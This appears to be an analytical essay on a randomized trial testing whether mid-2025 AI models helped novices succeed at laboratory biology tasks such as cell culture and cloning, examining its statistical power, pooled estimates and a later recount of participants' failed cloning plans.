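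In cell culture, people with models succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. The P value for the difference in success was just above the usual cut-off of 0.05 when everyone was included, and below it among people who attended regularly. The second comparison is a little less trustworthy because people chose whether to keep coming, although almost the same number dropped out of each group. Both P values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit. A two-sided test would give roughly 0.1 for the full groups. Models probably helped with cell culture, but it isn't certain.

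Just as important, 55% of the novices without a model kept a culture healthy using search engines and videos, although this is the standard example of a skill that people supposedly need a mentor to learn. That supports Jia and colleagues' view that people learn basic techniques fairly quickly. But the novices had about 150 hours to practise in a fully equipped laboratory that somebody else had set up and stocked.

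### What nine successes can show

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of people would finish the core sequence without models and 40.4% with them. Outside experts and experienced forecasters predicted lower rates, 12% and 27%, but only nine people finished.

With so few successes, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds. Starting from 6.6%, doubled odds would mean that about 12% of people finished:

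0.066/0.934 ≈ 0.07, doubled to 0.14, and 0.14/1.14 ≈ 12%

If models had raised completion from 6.6% to 12%, a trial like this would have missed the increase nearly two times in three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly notes that one or two lucky participants could change the result. Two more successes in the model group would have given it the higher completion rate.

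The trial's 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from about a quarter to 2.6, and the plausible gain is at most about 7 percentage points. Righetti's threshold for serious concern was a rise of 10 points among science and engineering graduates. The comparison is rough because most of the novices were still students and their tasks were simpler than real work, but a gain that large from mid-2025 models looks unlikely.

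Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that accounts for differences in task difficulty and people's ability. They estimated that AI models raise success on a typical task of this kind 1.42-fold, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Given the statistical model's assumptions, the true value has a 95% chance of lying in that range. If 30 of 100 novices would succeed at a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 43 would succeed if they also had an AI model, with a 95% interval of 22 to 79.

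The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so its result is only suggestive. The estimated chance of any benefit is about 85%, but the interval for the effect includes both a modest loss and more than a doubling, so I would be wary of relying on it much.

The pooled model's estimate for the core sequence is a 1.32-fold gain, whereas a 1.42-fold gain on each of three independent tasks would multiply to nearly threefold (1.42³). The estimate is probably lower because completing the sequence required cloning, and AI models didn't raise success at that step.

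### Further through the steps

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps and counted how many people completed each. The model group was ahead on every step except the last step of cloning.

The 22 steps are weaker evidence than 22 separate tests would be, because a person who completes the fifth step has already completed the four before it. A few extra people who get started can therefore raise the count at several later steps. Hong and colleagues draw a more cautious conclusion, estimating an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

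*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a comparison of the two studies from the University of Virginia, applies the 1.4-fold estimate to this progress through the steps, but the estimate is for completing a task. That makes it more relevant to misuse and less certain.

Getting further without finishing could still matter, because some of those who were ahead might have finished with more time. The trial stopped after eight weeks, and participants weren't allowed to study at home. In cell culture, the model group started faster and went on to have somewhat more successes. In cloning, the model group requested materials sooner but was no quicker to request the right ones, and at least as many people finished in the internet group as in the model group.

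Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that sterile technique and the look of healthy cells are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. This seems right, and it fits the sceptics' view of what written advice can't do. But YouTube is free to everyone, so people can pick up some of this skill without a mentor. YouTube was also compared with each model separately, and people who used three companies' models may have split their votes among them.

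People who used the models more did not clearly do better. Hong and colleagues could check this only for cell culture, where enough people succeeded. Heavier use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, but the 95% interval runs from 0.71 to 2.73, so heavy users' odds might have been much better or somewhat worse. People who are stuck also tend to ask more questions, which would hide a benefit. The result is a reason to doubt that more use automatically leads to more success, but it doesn't show that using the models was useless.

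### Hands, questions or advice

The models helped novices a lot on written tests but barely helped them finish the laboratory work. *From Protocol to Pipette* concludes that the mental obstacles to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. Some of the trial's evidence supports this interpretation. For example, the organisers added a looser standard for pipetting on the second day because so few people could meet the original one.

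The results for individual tasks fit less well with the idea that hands-on skill is the whole problem. When they planned the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that models would raise success in cell culture by only 5 percentage points, from 53% to 58%, and in cloning by 27 points, from 58.5% to 85.5%. Cloning begins with choices that a person can make at a computer, so a language model seemed likely to be most useful there. But the model group was 13.5 points ahead in cell culture, and only 12 of its 77 members succeeded at cloning. If hands-on skill were the whole problem, one would expect models to help more with cloning than with cell culture.

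Another possibility is that the novices asked poor questions. Hong and colleagues point out that specialists write the questions in tests such as VCT, whereas novices at the bench must write their own. They also report that 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although this count leaves out Claude, so it may be too high. The written study also supports this explanation, because even with a well-written question in front of them, novices lost many of the points that the models could have earned alone.

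The models' advice may also have been wrong. Hong and colleagues found that models often recommended the wrong materials for cloning. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

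These explanations overlap. A vague question makes a wrong answer more likely, and a novice who can't recognise the wrong answer will carry it out, perhaps skilfully. An observer who sees only that the experiment failed can't tell which of these problems caused the failure.

### Recounting the failed attempts

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, tried to separate bad plans from bad technique by going back to the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks for the cloning task. Before starting bench work, each participant had to choose the right combination of materials and a method that would join them.

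In the original data, Hong and colleagues coded 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials as choosing correctly. Only 12 went on to succeed, which seemed to show that the rest lacked hands-on skill.

But many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed that people often then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore recounted based on what each person used in their last attempt.

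| Stage of the cloning task | People in the model group |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Originally coded as choosing correctly | 56 |
| Used a workable combination in the last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Under the original coding, 12 of the 56 people who made a correct choice succeeded, or 21%. Under the new coding, 12 of 29 did, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%.

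Of the 60 people, 48 failed. In their last attempt, 31 of those 48 followed a plan that could not have worked at any level of hand skill, and the other 17 failed with a workable plan. This weakens the claim that the trial showed a barrier of hand skill, but the barrier remains, because more than half of the people with a workable plan still failed.

### How far to trust the 41%

With only 29 people, the margin of error is wide. The 95% interval for 12 out of 29 runs from about 26% to 59%.

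Counting last attempts may also push up the hands-on success rate. Suppose someone used the right combination, spoiled it through clumsy handling, concluded that the plan was wrong and switched to a worse one. In the recount, that person would be classed as having made a bad choice, when the original problem was technique. People who succeeded had no reason to switch. If five of the failures were like this, the hands-on success rate would be 12 of 34, or 35%. Some people may also have found the right plan only in the last days and run out of time to practise it, which would push the rate down.

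A bigger difficulty is that the 29 people were not a random sample. They had either received good advice or recognised bad advice, and people who can recognise bad advice may also be more careful at the bench. There is weak evidence for this elsewhere in the trial, since people in the internet group who scored higher on a nonverbal reasoning test were more likely to succeed at cell culture.

Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know whether the other 31 would have failed at the bench anyway. But we can see how much depends on the answer.

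| If the other 31 had followed a workable plan | Total successes out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Just as able as the 29 (41% succeed) | About 25 |
| Half as able (21% succeed) | About 18 |
| Unable to do the bench work | 12 |

Correct advice might therefore have doubled the number of successes, or made no difference at all. Something in between seems most likely.

These counts also cover only the people who had models. Wrong advice can explain why so few of them succeeded, but explaining why they did no better than the internet group requires the same breakdown for that group. Suppose that 12 people in the internet group also succeeded. If 29 people in that group had a workable plan, the models were no better than a search engine for planning, and the two groups were about equally good at the hands-on work. If 45 had a workable plan, the models actively misled people, and better models would look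 more likely to help novices than in the first case.

The recount also complicates a scenario in *From Protocol to Pipette*, in which a novice designs an experiment with AI and trained staff or robots carry it out. The author expects this to remove most of the laboratory barriers. But with mid-2025 models, only about half of the people who got as far as requesting materials for cloning ended up with a plan worth carrying out. Trained staff might have noticed the mistakes, but a robot probably wouldn't have.

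### What newer models might change

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and they expect that future trials could find greater uplift. This is probably the strongest reason not to take the Active Site result as reassurance about current models. The trial's participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last few days.

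However, a better answer to an old question does not show that the participant would have succeeded in the lab. A participant who got a different reply in the second week would have asked different questions in the third, so nobody can infer the rest of the conversation from the old transcripts. The participant would also have had to believe the answer, and in Zhang and colleagues' study, novices often had a better answer available than the one they submitted.

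The trial's results allow a rough estimate of how much perfect advice on this one choice could have helped. In the most generous case above, 25 people in the model group would have succeeded at cloning instead of 12. Four of the actual 12 finished the whole core sequence. If the same share of the 25 had finished, about eight of the group's 77 people would have done so, or 11%, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

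That would be a meaningful gain, but the odds would be only about 1.7 times as high. The trial had 36% power to detect a doubling, so a repeat of the same size would probably miss this smaller gain. Newer models might also help with the other tasks, which would make the effect larger and easier to detect.

No published laboratory trial seems to have tested novices with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues describe the other hands-on studies as rare and either short or limited to ten people or fewer. Cost is part of the reason, but time is the harder constraint. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. The trial also occupied a team of four for more than a year. METR thinks later trials can be faster, but the models that Hong and colleagues'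 participants used were already out of date when the results were published.
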